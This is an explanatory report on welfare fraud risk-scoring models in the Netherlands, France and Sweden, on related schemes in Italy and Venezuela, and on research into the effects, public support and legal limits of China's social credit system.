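The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, known as SyRI, combined files from different authorities to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. It grew out of earlier projects, including one in 2005 in which officials in 65 municipalities compared welfare claimants' water consumption with their declared living arrangements, because unusually high or low consumption may mean the declaration is false.

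Parliament gave SyRI a legal basis from 2014. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) sets out how it worked:

1. Two or more authorities, such as a city and the tax administration, asked the social affairs minister to run a project in a particular area.
2. A separate foundation linked their files, replaced names and addresses with codes and checked the data against a risk model.
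3. The foundation decoded the flagged cases and sent them to analysts at the ministry's inspectorate, who decided which were worth investigating.
4. The minister sent a risk report on each of those people or companies to the authorities that had asked for the project.

The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing, debts, education, pensions, benefits and past compliance with the law. The model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer ones, and flagged anyone whose total reached a cut-off. Parliament had heard a few examples, including a couple registered at different addresses who really lived together and a person with several lock-up garages who registered many vehicles in a short time. The government kept the actual list secret, arguing that people would otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection.

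The government did not have to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or that a risk report about them existed. People could ask to see the register of reports, but first they had to suspect that they were in it. A report could stay in the register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could request it.

A coalition of civil rights groups and two well-known writers sued the state in March 2018, and the largest trade union federation joined them. The state replied that SyRI did not predict anybody's behaviour. It said the system used a simple decision tree to find discrepancies between existing files, and that an official always examined these before taking a decision with legal consequences.

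The judges could not tell whether this was true, because the state had not shown them the model. They accepted that welfare fraud was serious, that the government had good reason to fight it with new technology and that SyRI was not using self-learning software at the time. But on 5 February 2020 they ruled that the law violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked.

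The court declared that the rules on SyRI had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal. The court did not find that SyRI discriminated. It noted that the government had used SyRI only in "problem districts", which created a risk of bias against poor people and immigrants, and it objected that the secrecy around the system made this risk impossible to assess. It also left open whether a risk report counted as an automated decision under data protection law.

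There is little evidence of what SyRI achieved. The government had started only five projects under the new law, and the claimants said these had produced nothing useful. There is equally little evidence of how many people were wrongly investigated as a result of SyRI, partly because they had no right to be told.

### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration also pays parents an allowance to help with childcare costs. Over more than a decade, it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay far more than they owed. This was coming to light while the SyRI case was in court.

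Parents had to prove what they had paid for childcare, including the share they had to cover themselves. If a form was missing or they had paid slightly too little, officials often demanded the whole year's allowance back. For a family with two children in full-time care, this could be tens of thousands of euros. Officials refused many parents a payment plan because they had supposedly acted in bad faith. Families lost homes and jobs over these debts.

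The administration also used a self-learning model to choose applications for manual checks. Its inputs included income and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the administration's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

Lighthouse Reports notes that the extent of the model's role in the scandal remains unclear. Officials also selected parents by other methods, such as investigating everyone who used a suspect childcare agency. Parents faced ruinous repayments because of how officials and courts applied the law. The model made things worse by sending more low-income and foreign parents into a process that treated small mistakes as fraud. Under a fairer process, a wrongly flagged parent might only have had to find some receipts.

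Parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament worked for years to make the facts public. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. The tax administration abandoned the model, and the state has been paying compensation since.

### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam used a risk score from 2017 to 2021 for its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. The consulting firm Accenture helped build it. On average, the city investigated about 1,000 people a year because of their scores.

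The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, relationships, money problems, mental health history and about 20 measures of language. The inputs also included caseworkers' personal impressions, some of them about how a claimant looked.

Lighthouse Reports asked cities and agencies across Europe for their risk-scoring models, and only Rotterdam handed over everything needed to run one. The city meant to withhold the training data and send only charts summarising it, but the code behind the charts contained the real records, without names. The journalists could therefore change one fact about each person and see how the score changed. To test the effect of gender, for example, they made one copy of the data in which everyone was a man and another in which everyone was a woman.

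| Comparison | How much more often the model flagged the first group |
|---|---|
| Poor Dutch and good Dutch | 2.2 times |
| Women and men | 1.25 times |
| Struggling mothers and men with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 times |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | More than 5 times |

Age affected the score more than any other factor, and younger people scored higher. But the training data contained only 52 people under 27. A representative set of the same size would have contained about 880.

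These tests show that the model treated groups differently, but not that it was wrong to do so. If young claimants broke the rules more often, an accurate model would also flag them more often. The city refused to say which people in the training data had broken the rules, so the journalists could not compare error rates between groups.

The overall accuracy of Rotterdam's model was poor. When the city investigated people at random, it found some breach of the rules in about 21 per cent of cases. In its own evaluation, the city rated the model 50 per cent better than random selection. If that means investigations found breaches 50 per cent more often, the model would have raised the rate to about 32 per cent, or roughly 315 of every 1,000 investigations instead of 210. The city would still have investigated the other 685 people without finding a breach.

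Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the city's figures for Lighthouse Reports, called the model "essentially random guessing". Her description is a little harsh if the extra hundred or so cases were real. But many of them may have been unintentional mistakes, and to find them the city put the burden of investigation on people who were already struggling.

Some investigations involved only bank statements or proof of address. In others, officials visited people's homes and reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes to find out who lived there. Small errors led to cuts, large repayment demands or the loss of all benefits. The people Lighthouse Reports (2023) traced included Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two whom the city had investigated repeatedly.

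Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021. According to a WIRED article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, it did so because outside auditors had found that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results. The city told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had also found bias, and that it had changed the inputs four times without removing it. It accepted the journalists' main findings and agreed that the language data were an unacceptable stand-in for a migrant background. The city also confirmed that it had not used the code's built-in test for bias against particular groups.

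In defence of its checks, the city also argued that finding a change in someone's income early can help them, because the longer it goes unnoticed, the more they have to pay back. This is a fair point, but it supports frequent, friendly reminders to everyone at least as much as it supports a secret ranking.

### The French family benefits score

France's family benefits agency, Cnaf, pays benefits to 13.8 million households, which include about 32 million people. Every month it calculates a score for nearly all of these households.

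The agency replaced its model in January 2026. According to Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), the new model estimates how likely a household is to have been overpaid by more than 600 euros over six months. Overpayments do not always involve fraud, because benefits depend on income, work and family circumstances, which people often report late or wrongly.

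The agency is running two versions of the model side by side while it switches to forms pre-filled with claimants' income. The older version has 17 inputs and the newer one 11. The inputs include household income, benefits received over the past year, self-employment, children over 19 and how often a household has gone on and off the minimum income benefit. One new input is whether claimants correct the pre-filled income downwards. Such corrections are rare and usually mistaken, according to the minutes of an ethics committee meeting (Cnaf, 2025). Households that made two corrections of at least 150 euros each were 2.9 times as likely to be in the group the model is designed to identify.

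That input has a sensible basis, but it may discourage people from correcting real errors in a form. Now that the list of inputs is public, a cautious claimant might accept an income figure that is too high and lose money.

The agency excluded nationality, gender and address from the new model, along with records of earlier checks and of how people used its website. It kept income, which it considers unavoidable. In 2024, under the previous model, the score accounted for less than 1 per cent of the agency's 31.5 million checks, but most of those checks were automatic comparisons of data. It accounted for 6.5 per cent, or about 160,000, of the 2.5 million checks in which staff asked for documents or met the claimant.

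In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, to stop the national family benefits fund (CNAF) from scoring benefit recipients. Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026. *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), by La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights group leading the case, lists low income, unemployment and receiving minimum income or disability benefits among the factors that raise a score.

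In October 2025 the Defender of Rights, the French ombudsman, sent the court an opinion that confirmed serious discrimination, according to La Quadrature du Net, one of the challengers. The group also obtained a 2025 study in which, it says, the agency's own statisticians acknowledge the discriminatory effects. La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court that the study covers both the old model and the new one, so replacing the model would not by itself settle the matter.

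Cnaf answers that a human inspector decides whether to carry out each check and can consider other information, and that the purpose is to pay everyone the right amount. But at a November 2025 meeting, its ethics committee heard that a court could treat the selection as an automated decision if the score in practice determines what the inspector does, and that a debate about switching to random checks would be hard to avoid, according to the minutes (Cnaf, 2025).

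The main disagreement is about what counts as discrimination. Poor households may well be overpaid more often, because their benefits change whenever someone takes a few weeks of temporary work. A model that flags them could be accurate and still lead to more home visits for people because they are poor. The state wrote the complicated rules that cause many of these errors, so it could reduce the errors by simplifying the rules or filling in the forms itself, as it has begun to do.

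The model is designed to find overpayments, although the agency says its checks also find people who have received too little. A model designed to find underpayments would put different people at the top of the list.

Campaigners published the code of older versions in late 2023, and the agency released the code and weights of its current model in January 2026. Outsiders can now calculate how much each input affects the score, which was never possible with SyRI. La Quadrature du Net expected the court to hold a hearing in the spring of 2026. It is unclear whether the court has ruled since.

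Cnaf, the French family benefits agency, reported that it detected 508.8 million euros of fraud in 2025, up from 449.2 million in 2024. These totals include fraud found by all its methods, so they give little indication of how much the risk score contributes.

### A new French score for jobseekers

France's public employment service, France Travail, is testing a model that selects which jobseekers to check for breaches of their duty to look for work. La Quadrature du Net and the investigative unit of Radio France revealed the test in July 2026, based on an internal document.

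France Travail, the French public employment agency, wants to use a model to choose which jobseekers to check. The model sorts people into "suspect" and "not suspect" using 26 inputs, including education, recent interviews, how visible a person's profile is to recruiters and past breaches of the rules (Olcina, 2026, *France Travail veut utiliser l'IA pour choisir les demandeurs d'emploi à contrôler*). The family benefits agency left earlier checks out of its model, but France Travail's model uses past breaches to predict new ones. Someone who once missed an appointment may therefore face more checks, as Chinese companies with bad grades do.

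France Travail, the French public employment service, trained its model for scoring jobseekers on 60,000 earlier checks (Leclerc, *France Travail utilise désormais un algorithme pour noter chaque demandeur d'emploi*, 2026) and has tried it on 7,000 files (Clubic, *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d’emploi*, 2026). It wants to extend the model to other groups and produce a monthly list of people to check. La Quadrature du Net estimates that this could mean scoring more than 6 million people, including recipients of the minimum income benefit, who now have to register with the service.

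France Travail says that its model replaces preconceptions with objective criteria, and the model does not impose penalties. The pressure on staff may matter more, because inspectors with so many files have little time to question why a name is on the list. The number of checks rose from 200,000 in 2017 to 944,000 in 2025, and the government's target for 2027 is 1.5 million.

### Sweden's parental benefit model

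The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, began using a machine learning model in 2013. The agency used it, among other things, to select parents for checks on temporary parental benefit, which replaces income when a parent misses work to look after a sick child. Parents sometimes claim the benefit for days when they worked or the child was at school.

A high enough score automatically triggered an investigation, Computer Weekly reports. Amnesty International distinguishes two kinds of investigation. In a standard check, a caseworker allows for the possibility that a parent made an honest mistake, such as writing down the wrong date. If the agency suspects intent, a specialist unit investigates.

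The first warning came in 2018 from the Inspectorate for Social Insurance, the state body that supervises the agency, which concluded that the model did not treat applicants equally. The agency rejected the analysis and kept using the model. Lighthouse Reports explains that the agency later refused to give journalists the data behind the report, but the inspectorate released them under freedom of information law.

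The data covered more than 6,000 people whom the model had flagged in 2017. Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found that the model had selected too many women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without a university education. According to Computer Weekly, it was also largely ineffective at finding men and rich people who had cheated. This second result is more damaging than anything in the Rotterdam tests because it is based on comparing the scores with what investigators found, so the agency could not answer it just by saying that some groups cheat more.

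The journalists did not have the model, and their data were seven years old when they published. The agency could have improved the model since then, but it had given outsiders no way to check.

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an investigation in June 2025. Its letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cited the journalists' article. The agency suspended the model during the investigation. IMY then closed the case, in *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, without telling parents who were investigated because of the model whether it was lawful. In a report to the government on its use of AI, Försäkringskassan itself lists discrimination, the amplification of human errors and a lack of transparency among the risks.

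### Bologna's citizen wallet

In March 2022 the northern Italian city of Bologna announced a "smart citizen wallet", an app that would give residents points for sorting their rubbish, using public transport, saving energy or avoiding municipal fines. Residents could exchange the points for discounts and other rewards. Joining would be voluntary, and nobody would lose anything for having few points.

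The wallet would have recorded conduct without making predictions, so it resembles the city apps in Fuzhou and Xiamen much more than Rotterdam's model. Newspapers quickly compared it to Chinese social credit, but city officials rejected the comparison and likened the wallet to a supermarket loyalty card.

Italy's data protection authority opened an inquiry into this and similar local projects in June 2022, before the European Union adopted its prohibition on social scoring. It was concerned that awarding points to citizens could affect their rights, especially those of vulnerable people. For example, a resident who cannot use a bus because of a disability would find some of the points hard to earn. The plan and the inquiry are well documented, but there is little evidence that the city ever ran the wallet in the form it announced.

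### Venezuela's homeland card

President Nicolás Maduro's government introduced Venezuela's homeland card, the *carnet de la patria*, in early 2017. People use the identity card, which has a QR code, to receive cash bonuses, subsidised food and other benefits. During the country's economic collapse, many families could not eat properly without these benefits.

In November 2018 Reuters reported that the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE had helped build the database behind the card. According to employees of the card system and screenshots Reuters saw, the database could hold a person's income, property, medical history, social media presence and party membership, as well as whether they had voted. The government said at the time that about 18 million people, more than half the population, had a card. ZTE confirmed that it had supplied the database and said it had obeyed the law.

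During Venezuela's May 2018 presidential election, government supporters set up stalls near polling stations where voters could have their cards scanned. Maduro had spoken of a prize for those who did. The ballot was secret, and a scan could record only that somebody had turned up.

There is no good evidence that Venezuela calculates a loyalty score for each cardholder, but officials can put pressure on people without one. A mother who depends on a monthly food box, and who has just let a party worker scan her card outside the polling station, may not want to rely on the ballot being secret.

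## What is known about effects on behaviour and public support

The Supreme People's Court judges its blacklist largely by how many debtors pay. By early 2026, 18.85 million debtors had met their obligations under pressure from credit penalties, according to court figures published by Huanqiu in March. Removals through credit repair had exceeded new listings for seven quarters in a row. Cao reported in China Daily that Shao Changmao, deputy head of the court's enforcement department, called the shrinking blacklist a "positive signal" that the measures were working.

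These figures don't show how many debtors paid because of the blacklist. Suppose a court lists 100 debtors and 40 of them pay within a year. If 30 would have paid anyway, because the court was about to find their savings, the list caused only 10 payments, but a count of debtors who paid after listing would include all 40.

There seems to be no controlled study of whether listing makes debtors pay. Such a study would be difficult because courts use other enforcement powers around the time they list someone. In 2025 they used mediation, settlements and compulsory enforcement to recover about 45.9 billion yuan in cases over wages, maintenance and similar claims. Comparing listed debtors with unlisted ones would not help much, since judges are supposed to list the debtors who behave worst.

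Judges can already delay listing debtors who are willing to pay. Courts could measure how much earlier listing adds to payments, at least among fairly cooperative debtors, by choosing at random which of these debtors get extra time and comparing what the two groups pay.

### Threats and shaming in private lending

Researchers have tested public shaming more directly in private lending. *Shaming Microloan Delinquents* describes a randomised experiment with loan applicants from 40 Chinese villages. A microlender warned on the application form that it might write the names of borrowers who were 40 days late on a blackboard outside its village office. The warning reduced the share of borrowers who fell behind by 18.6 per cent from a baseline of 79.5 per cent, and the individual delinquency rate by 5.6 per cent from 15.2 per cent. Whether these reductions are relative or in percentage points,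 more than 60 per cent of the warned borrowers still fell behind.

Shaming late borrowers can make them less likely to repay. *Angry Borrowers* examines a tactic in which debt collectors targeted late borrowers' social circles. The collectors had too many cases to pursue them all, so the researchers could estimate what happened to similar loans that nobody pursued. The tactic substantially increased defaults, especially among men and people who could borrow elsewhere. The researchers think angry borrowers retaliated by not paying.

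Chinese courts threaten defaulters with penalties in enforcement notices and shame them by showing their names on cinema screens. The village experiment supports the use of warnings, while the debt-collection study gives reason to doubt the shaming. But defaulters who pay the court can get off the list and fly again, so even angry ones have a reason to pay. Neither study tested penalties that can be lifted by paying.

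### Companies in pilot cities

The central authorities chose 11 cities for a social credit pilot in 2015 and about 30 more in 2016, including Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Most studies of companies compare changes at companies in these cities with changes at companies elsewhere over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if violations fell by 30 per cent in pilot cities and 20 per cent elsewhere, economists would attribute the extra ten percentage points to the pilot.

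*Can Building the Social Credit System Curb Companies' Environmental Dishonesty* (Zuo, Qiu and Jiang, 2023) studied heavily polluting companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2012 to 2019. The social credit pilots reduced the frequency of environmental violations by an average of 13.49 per cent. The effect was stronger where people trusted the government more and where the media and residents paid more attention to pollution.

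This result is one of the more encouraging ones because it concerns conduct that harms people. But if the data count only violations that officials recorded, they can't show whether companies polluted less or officials recorded less. The central ranking now puts pressure on cities to keep visible fines low. If the pilot cities were under the same pressure, some of the improvement could come from officials recording fewer violations. Measuring the companies' emissions would help show whether pollution fell.

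Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Does the social credit system construction reduce enterprises' overinvestment*, studied companies that invested more than a statistical model predicted from their size, growth, debt and other features. Using 12,155 yearly observations from 2012 to 2023, they found that the pilots reduced this excess by about a tenth (0.368, against an average of 3.535). Before the pilots began, trends did not differ significantly between companies inside and outside the pilots, which makes the comparison more credible.

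Zhang and colleagues' explanation is less convincing. They write that the pilots improved the business environment by 98.9 per cent, but their estimate is a rise of 0.989 points on an index that averages about 77, or 1.3 per cent. The index also measures how well a city has built its credit information system and how it supervises credit, so a city that joins a pilot will tend to score higher even if nothing changes for its companies.

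The study also leaves out every year in which a company invested less than predicted, so it cannot show whether companies dropped only their wasteful projects or some good ones as well.

Other researchers credit the same reform with very different benefits. Cao, Xing and Zhou (2025) studied companies from 2010 to 2022 and found that the reform raised their output relative to inputs, especially in private companies. Han and Li (2026), in *How Does Building the Social Credit System Foster Entrepreneurship*, found that it made companies more entrepreneurial, but more so in state-owned ones. These results could all be true, but they could also reflect something else that changed in the pilot cities, which the authorities did not choose at random.

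None of these studies can measure the effect of the court's blacklist. It has covered the whole country since 2013, so its effects appear in both groups of cities and largely cancel out. The studies measure only the effects of what the pilot cities did in addition.

### After a company is blacklisted

*Dishonesty Punishment, Deterrence Spillovers and the Tax Compliance of Companies Linked by Common Shareholders* (Lai and Liu, 2025) gives more direct evidence of the effect of a listing. The study followed companies on China's main stock exchanges from 2014 to 2022. When a court listed one company as a defaulter, other companies with some of the same shareholders began to comply better with tax rules, although no court had listed them. The effect was stronger where courts were more efficient.

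The shareholders may have put pressure on managers after seeing the consequences of a listing. But Lai and Liu also found that regulators watched the linked companies more closely, which could have produced the same improvement without a public blacklist. The study measures tax compliance, not whether the blacklisted company paid its creditor.

Defaulters can also make borrowing harder for honest companies nearby. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2020) used the court's list in *When the City Gate Catches Fire* and found that companies had more trouble raising money in places with more corporate defaulters, where banks lent less and charged more. Private companies were affected more than state-owned ones.

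This supports the official argument that unpaid debts hurt other people, but not the claim that blacklisting fixes the problem. A weak local economy could cause both the defaults and the cautious lending. Publishing the list might make things worse for honest companies if banks treat a long list of local defaulters as a warning about the whole area.

### Better grades and better conduct

Tax officials have also claimed success. A finance professor told China Daily that the tax blacklist had "proved to be effective", and the newspaper's article, *Regulator plans blacklist to prevent corporate tax offenses*, reported that 998 companies had paid what they owed by the end of 2017. It gave no figure for how many similar companies would have paid without a blacklist.

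There is better evidence on the effects of good tax grades. China began publishing the names of top-rated taxpayers in 2015, and exporters often advertise the grade to foreign buyers online. *The Real Effects of Administrative Disclosure on Cross Border Trade*, an April 2026 paper, estimates that publication raised these companies' exports by 7.4 per cent. The grade is clearly worth having, but the result does not show that companies became more honest, because foreign buyers may only have learned which ones already were.

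A valuable grade also gives companies a reason to seek points. A bakery that files every return on time but hides part of its income keeps its points until an auditor notices. To test whether companies with good grades behave better, researchers have to look at something the grade does not directly measure.

*The spillover effect of tax system improvement* examines companies' accounts. Companies rated A made fewer discretionary accruals, accounting adjustments that depend on managers' judgement and can make profits look better than they are. This is some evidence against the idea that companies change only what earns them points. The researchers compared A-rated companies with similar lower-rated ones, but a company that hires a good finance director might improve both its tax filing and its accounts regardless of the rating.

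The clearest evidence of people gaming points comes from local schemes for residents. In Meritown, for example, Liu found fabricated records. In Zhejiang, politically connected companies scored higher, although there was no clear evidence that they obeyed the law better. This is favouritism at least as much as gaming.

Users of commercial scores may have gamed them in a milder way. *What do people in China think about 'social credit' monitoring* (Good Authority, 2019) reports that Chinese internet users surveyed in 2018 said they had changed their behaviour in only a few areas, such as mobile payments, online shopping and obeying traffic rules. Obeying traffic rules is an improvement, but paying by phone more often may raise a Sesame Credit score without making anyone more trustworthy.

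### Scores and trust between strangers

The State Council wants social credit to make people trust one another more. *Social credit scores reduce interpersonal cooperation and trust* (Genevsky, 2025) tested whether seeing a score has this effect. Participants answered questions about their finances, education and moral behaviour, then received a grade of A, B or C. They believed the grade reflected their answers, but Genevsky had assigned it at random.

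In one experiment, Genevsky had 1,116 online participants play a game in groups of four. Each player decided how much of a 50-cent bonus to put into a common pot, which was then tripled and divided equally. People contributed less when they could see each other's grades. Those with an A gave the least, and everyone gave less to groups with low grades.

In another experiment, 773 students could send up to ten credits to a partner, who received three times that amount and chose how much to return. Students sent 0.17 credits less on average when they could see grades. This effect is very small, and some of it may be due to the order of the rounds, because the one without grades always came first. The other person's grade mattered more. For the same transfer, people returned about 0.4 credits more for each step up in the sender's grade, so low-graded people got less back when they trusted someone.

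A further 557 students rated players whose grades and past contributions they could see. Low-graded players got slightly less credit for being generous, but contributing one or two dollars more, out of a possible ten, made up for a whole grade in how much students wanted to play with them. Genevsky's conclusion that a low grade creates a bias that resists contrary evidence therefore seems too strong.

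A real score might help people more than a random one, because it could contain some information about who is reliable. The participants were also online workers and students at a Dutch university, not residents of a Chinese city. Even so, showing people scores made them trust each other less in this study, so officials cannot assume that it will increase trust.

### Kostka's survey of internet users

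In 2018, Genia Kostka, a professor of Chinese politics at the Freie Universität Berlin, ran the first major survey of what Chinese people think of social credit. Its sample of 2,209 internet users aged 14 to 65 matched China's online population in age, gender and region. According to MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular*, 80 per cent approved of social credit systems, and half of all respondents approved strongly. Another 19 per cent neither approved nor disapproved, and 1 per cent disapproved.

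Most respondents were probably thinking of a commercial scheme like Sesame Credit. More than 80 per cent used one, while only 7 per cent thought they were part of a local government scheme. Forty-three per cent of respondents lived in places with a government pilot, but only 11 per cent of that group knew they were in it. These figures imply that perhaps a third of the people who thought they were in a local scheme lived somewhere without one.

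Approval was highest among richer, better-educated, urban and older people, although Kostka had expected educated city residents to worry more about their freedom. They also had the most to gain, because benefits such as deposit-free bicycles and faster hotel check-in are of little use in villages that don't offer them. Many respondents also saw social credit as a way to deal with fraud and unsafe food. About 76 per cent saw a lack of trust as a problem in Chinese society, and 72 per cent said that a company's social credit assessment influenced what they bought.

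Fifty-nine per cent of respondents trusted the central government most to run a national system. Only 9 per cent chose local governments and under 2 per cent chose private companies, even though most respondents used schemes run by private companies.

In interviews, some people worried that the powerful would not face the same rules, or that someone who had been ill for a long time would struggle to repair a low score. People who thought private schemes calculated scores fairly and openly were more likely to approve, even though the companies kept their formulas secret.

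### What happens when people learn about repression

Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao tested whether people approve of social credit partly because they do not know how officials can use it against critics. In 2019 they surveyed 750 students at three elite universities in eastern, northern and western China, and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group read about the system's use in keeping order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident. Another read about its use in repression, such as punishing someone who had criticised the government. A third read about both, and a control group read about neither.

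SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a Stanford summary of a study, reports that students' average support for the system was 7.5 out of 10. Learning about repression lowered support by 12 per cent, or about 0.9 points, while learning about public order did not raise it. The drop was larger among students who got their news only from state media.

Such information is rare in the Chinese press. The researchers read 646 reports on social credit from three major state media outlets and found that only about 18 (2.8 per cent) were at all negative. Just one contained a sentence about possible political repression. Meanwhile, at least ten local governments had rules for punishing petitioners or protesters through their schemes.

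The experiment shows that ignorance explains part of the support, but probably not most of it. Students who learned about repression still gave the system about 6.6 out of 10 on average. But they read only a short text, and might have reacted more strongly to a case involving someone they knew.

The researchers also used a national online survey of 2,028 people. Those who had heard about social credit through state media supported it more, although people who choose state media may already be more supportive of the government. Sixty-two per cent of respondents said they would look at a low-scoring friend differently or hesitate to think well of them. This fits Genevsky's finding that a low grade reduces goodwill towards a person.

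*Media framing and public support for China's social credit system* (Xu, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 1,600 people in China. Some read a critical description of the kind common in Western media, and others read a Chinese one. The Western description lowered support only when participants also learned that the system monitors social behaviour. People seem to object less to a record of unpaid debts than to officials judging their private lives, and a single approval figure for "social credit" does not show this difference.

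### How far to believe the answers

Chinese respondents may hide criticism because they fear that the authorities will find out. Kostka compared the survey with interviews, which also showed high approval. This is some reassurance, but people who are afraid to express criticism in a survey may be even more afraid to do so in an interview.

Researchers can reduce respondents' fear of answering honestly with a list experiment. They show half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the social credit system". Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals their view of the sensitive one. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.6, about 60 per cent support the system. If 80 per cent had said yes to a direct question, self-censorship would account for roughly 20 points. There seems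 to be no published estimate of this kind for social credit.

Another survey suggests that fear does not fully explain public support for social credit. SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China* describes a 2020 survey of 1,173 urban adults by Chuncheng Liu, one of the sociologists who studied Meritown. Support was high overall but lower among Communist Party members and others close to the state. If respondents had only been saying what was safe, Party members should have been among the most enthusiastic. Liu suggests that people with middling ties to the state resent the extra scrutiny but lack the power to escape it.

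The other finding concerns a different policy, a proposed public security law. In *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, Fisman, Li and Miao (2025) showed people in China short videos about the law and asked if they would send the government feedback. Critical videos raised the share willing to send opposing feedback by 6.6 percentage points, or 58 per cent, which implies that about 11 per cent of people who saw neither kind of video were willing to object. Nationalist videos lowered the share by 4.8 points. Some Chinese citizens are evidently willing to criticise a policy to the government, but how many depends heavily on what they have just watched.

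Sampling may be a bigger problem than fear. Online surveys miss people who are not online, many of them old or rural, and Liu's survey covered only cities. Online surveys also include very few people whom the system has punished. In mid-2018, 4.4 million of China's 1.4 billion people were on the court's list, so a random sample of 2,209 would include fewer than ten of them. Kostka's respondents were therefore judging a system that had mostly given them discounts. The survey is also more than eight years old, and opinion may have changed since officials used credit blacklists during the pandemic.

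### A survey on trust registers in Slovenia

Few studies have examined how people outside China would react to such a system. In *State surveillance in the digital age*, Turha, Vrhovec and Bernik (2024) asked Slovenians about a "trust register", an official register that assesses people's financial, social, moral and political behaviour and rewards or penalises them for it. They chose this neutral term because Chinese social credit has a bad reputation in the West.

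The survey ran from August to December 2021 and had 147 usable responses. The researchers recruited people mainly by posting in 69 Facebook groups, and 71 per cent of the respondents were women. The sample is not representative of Slovenia's population. The researchers studied which opinions were correlated, but do not report what share of respondents approved.

People who thought a register would be useful viewed it more positively, and those who thought it would help fight crime or protect national security were more likely to find it useful. Trust in the government was not clearly linked to their attitude. Of five privacy concerns, only worry about data collection was linked to finding the register less useful.

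The main result is nearly circular, since respondents who call a register "useful" will usually also call it "beneficial". The survey questions explain the weak results on privacy more simply than indifference does, because they asked whether people worried about personal data on e-government websites, not in a trust register. Someone may be happy to give a tax website their address and still object to an official register of their morals.

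## Legal limits and the dispute over accountability

Before December 2020, Chinese agencies could add penalties for blacklisted people by signing an agreement with one another. That month, the State Council issued guidelines requiring a basis in law or central policy for every record, listing and penalty. DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions Concerning Further Perfecting Structures to Restrain Trust-Breaking* (2020) is a full translation of the guidelines.

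### The rule that penalties need a legal basis

To stop people from letting their dogs run loose, a district government might want to record offenders and refuse them business subsidies. Under the guidelines, the conduct must be listed in the national catalogue of public credit information or a local supplement. The district also needs a document with legal force, such as a fine or a court judgment, to show that a particular person did it. Refusing subsidies needs its own legal basis and must fit the seriousness of the offence.

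The district may not add a penalty because it finds the existing fine for loose dogs too weak. It has to propose a change in the law instead. The guidelines contain several other protections:

- Authorities must give the public at least 30 days to comment on the criteria for a national blacklist.
- No department may force banks or trade associations to punish blacklisted people.
- Officials must be lenient towards minors and towards minor or unintentional breaches.
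- Officials who record or punish conduct outside the permitted lists are liable for it.

A legal basis is fairly easy to create, however. Pekingnology's *Beijing reins in the social credit system to prevent official abuse* explains that "laws" come from the national legislature, while "regulations" can come from the State Council or local people's congresses. Kuo (2024), in *Social Credit System in China*, counted 20 provincial-level governments with their own social credit laws. A city that wants to punish dog owners can ask its legislature for a regulation. This takes longer than issuing a notice and happens in public, which is a modest restraint.

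The 2020 guidelines also let agencies base a penalty on a central policy document alone. The March 2025 guidelines ended that practice. Both sets of guidelines are themselves policy documents, so the leadership could relax them without a vote in the legislature.

### Automated decisions

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 covers decisions that a computer program makes by assessing someone's behaviour, health, finances or credit. Article 24 requires anyone using such a program to be open about the decision and ensure the result is fair. If a decision greatly affects a person's rights or interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision that a program made alone.

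These rights apply to only part of the social credit system. A judge, not a program, puts the builder on the defaulter list, and the ticketing system that refuses the builder a ticket only carries out the court's order. The bakery's grade concerns a company, so it is mostly not personal information. A city score calculated by a statistical model, as in Fuzhou, comes closest to being covered, but losing a subway discount is hardly a major effect.

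A low rating can also influence an official who formally makes the decision, a kind of harm that worries the legal scholar Lin Jianxing. The person affected would have to show that the rating, rather than the official's own judgment, determined the outcome.

### The draft law of 2022

The national legislature put research on a social credit law into its plans in 2018. In November 2022 the NDRC and the central bank published a draft and invited comments until 14 December. Huld writes in *Building China's Social Credit System* that the draft had 110 articles in 11 chapters. It would have brought the catalogue, the list of penalties, public credit evaluation and credit repair under one statute.

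The draft law's main weakness was that it defined untrustworthy conduct as conduct that state bodies had lawfully found "as not complying with integrity". Trauth-Goik and Sel (2022), in *What's new about China's new (draft) social credit law?*, point out that the draft never defines integrity, although nearly half of its articles use the word. If an official decides that playing loud music in a park shows a lack of integrity, the definition gives the musician no basis for disputing the decision.

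Local laws define social credit more clearly. Shanghai's 2017 regulation defined it as how far a person or organisation complies with legal and contractual obligations, and Kuo found that other provinces had copied this definition. Under it, playing loud music, for example, counts towards a person's social credit only if it breaks a law or a contract.

Trauth-Goik and Sel also criticise the draft for ignoring the effects of public shaming. Article 50 called for more publicity about untrustworthy people, and Article 91 allowed private organisations and individuals to restrict people with poor credit. Earlier research had found that people shunned blacklisted acquaintances and stopped doing business with them. A court can lift a travel ban in three days, but the shunning may continue afterwards.

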